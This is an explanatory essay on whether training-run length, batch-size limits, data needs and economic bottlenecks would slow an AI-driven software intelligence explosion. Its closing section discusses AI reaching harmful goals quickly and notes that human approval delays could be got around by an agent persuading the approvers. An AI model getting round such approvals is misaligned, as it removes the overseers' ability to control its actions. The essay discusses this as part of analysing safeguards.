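The first doubling saves more than three weeks, and the third saves less than one. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with models that refine a whole passage of text instead of writing it word by word. In these experiments, a model of a given size needed a minimum number of steps to reach a given level of performance, even with well-tuned settings.

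Better methods can reduce the number of steps. The critical batch size grows during training, so in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues started with small batches and enlarged them along the way. Their model with a billion weights performed slightly better than the original version after 43 percent fewer steps. In an older example, Google's language model BERT originally took three days to train. *The Limit of the Batch Size* (2020) describes how researchers used larger batches and more hardware to cut this to 76 minutes and eventually to 44, about a hundredth of the original time.

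Developers can also make each step faster by dividing the model itself among more chips. The chips must then exchange more data, and eventually the delays in sending it outweigh the gain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that, with 2024 technology, moving data would start to waste much of the chips' capacity in three-month runs above about 10^28 operations, a hundred times the size of the largest run at the time. By their calculation, a run above about 10^31 operations would be impossible in three months. They expected better connections between chips to raise these limits at most a hundredfold. Going further would require larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers.

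Large batches have a further drawback when training data are scarce. Developers then train on the same text many times, and the model may start to memorise it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that smaller batches then work better, probably because their noisier adjustments make memorising harder. With a short deadline, a model of 1.5 billion parameters did best with a large batch on 64 chips. With four times as long, a small batch on 16 chips gave a better result. Using the extra chips to enlarge the batch would have made the model worse.

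Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Getting nearly all the benefit from the data would take about 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds each, they would take 22.6 years on about 6,100 chips, far fewer than the largest companies have. The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, and no company would wait that long. A company could instead stop sooner and accept a slightly worse model, use larger batches, or pay for faster steps. In a simulation of the smaller model, using eight times as many chips with the same batch size made training 2.7 times as fast.

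### Retraining when AI improves AI

Some researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster, even without new chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion. If each new generation has to train from scratch, the months of training could slow it down.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay from retraining in two ways. The first uses a simple growth model in which the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, or six times if models must be retrained. The first five doublings make research twice as fast, and the sixth halves the computation needed for training, so that training runs also take half as long. Each doubling of the pace therefore takes about 20 percent longer with retraining.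 In a more extreme case, progress needs only one doubling of efficiency to become twice as fast without retraining, and two with it.

The second estimate uses spreadsheets that start when AI has just taken over the research, with software efficiency doubling about once a month. The table gives the time until capability rises without limit, which can happen only in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
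|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining now makes the process two to three and a half times as long. The delay is larger than in the first estimate because the spreadsheets start with long training runs and rapid research, whereas the growth model assumes that runs have already been getting shorter. Part of the delay comes from having less computing power for research, rather than from waiting, because the version with retraining uses half of its computing power for training.

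Both estimates depend on turning more efficient training into shorter training. An improvement halves the length of a run only if it halves the number of steps or the time per step. If a better algorithm needs half as many chips but the same number of steps and time per step, the run takes as long as before. The developer could use the spare chips for larger batches, but the savings would shrink as they did in the 90-day example. Forethought accepts that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't spread the work over enough chips.

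Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show how a long series of training runs could still finish quickly. If the first takes T months and each later one takes a fraction k of the time of the one before, the total for any number of runs stays below:

T / (1 − k)

If the first run takes two months, the total never exceeds eight months with k = 0.75 or 20 months with k = 0.9.

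A minimum length for each run would change this result. Suppose the first run takes 60 days, each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and none can take less than a week. The first eight runs take 216 days. Without the minimum, all later runs would fit into another 24 days, however many there were. But because the minimum makes each of them take a week, only three fit. Progress could continue after that, at one run a week.

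Eth and Davidson also point out that developers can improve a system without retraining it from scratch, for example by giving it better instructions and tools or briefly training it further. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent if hardware stays constant and nothing in society prevents it. Their estimate allows for the possibility that limited computing power will slow experiments, even if training time doesn't.

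Training data could cause delays too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that progress will slow once AI systems have to create better examples than people can provide. It argues that even if every stage takes 50 percent longer, each can still be shorter than the one before, so progress still accelerates. This holds if the delay shrinks along with the rest of the stage, but a fixed wait of a month at every stage would have the same effect as a minimum length for training runs.

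To learn ordinary jobs, AI systems would need data from the real world. Forethought thinks that AI researchers could invent a method that learns from as little data as a person does, and that gathering the data might then take a few months. This is plausible for jobs where mistakes show up quickly. An AI learning which operations help patients five years later would still need records from five years after surgery, though many already exist.

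### Costly tasks and slow tasks

Economists study a related limit called weak links, tasks that hold back total output however much the other tasks improve. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models output Y as depending on the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on of many tasks, where more of one is a poor substitute for less of another. For two tasks and one possible degree of substitution, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If the two amounts start equal and machines make the first unlimited, output only doubles, as Amdahl's law would predict. Jones and Tonetti fitted the full model to US data. In their simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060.

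A task that stays costly limits the amount of output, whereas one that stays slow delays it. In the two-task example, if half of the workers did the first task, they can now move to the second, which doubles the second task's output and makes total output four times what it was. Extra workers can't make a cell culture grow faster. But a slow task doesn't have to limit how much an economy produces each year. Ten-year-old whisky takes little labour, and a distillery that fills ten times as many barrels will have ten times as much to sell after ten years.

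*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to an earlier version of the weak-links model, objects that the model spreads innovation over all tasks, when companies would have strong reasons to direct it at the bottlenecks. If a bottleneck task was costly, they would look for ways to use less labour. Making a slow task cheaper wouldn't speed it up, so they would need a method with a shorter minimum time.

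### Goals that need no new experiments

Slow experiments and construction give little protection against goals that someone can reach with existing knowledge and equipment, because such goals require almost no new rounds of experiments and almost no build time. Some of the people most worried about rapid, dangerous AI progress make this point, and so does Luuk, who doubts that an AI could quickly invent powerful new physical technology. Luuk makes a similar exception for purely digital goals, where an AI can test its ideas at computer speed.

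Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits. Production requires every essential link to work, but damaging a single link can be enough to cause great harm.

People can deliberately add waits where physical processes impose none. Luuk recommends that important actions require independent approval. In a simulation with fast digital tests, slow approvals cut a skilled agent's speed advantage over a less skilled one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Unlike the time concrete takes to harden, an approval delay could be shortened by persuasion, so it works only if the agent can't get around it.
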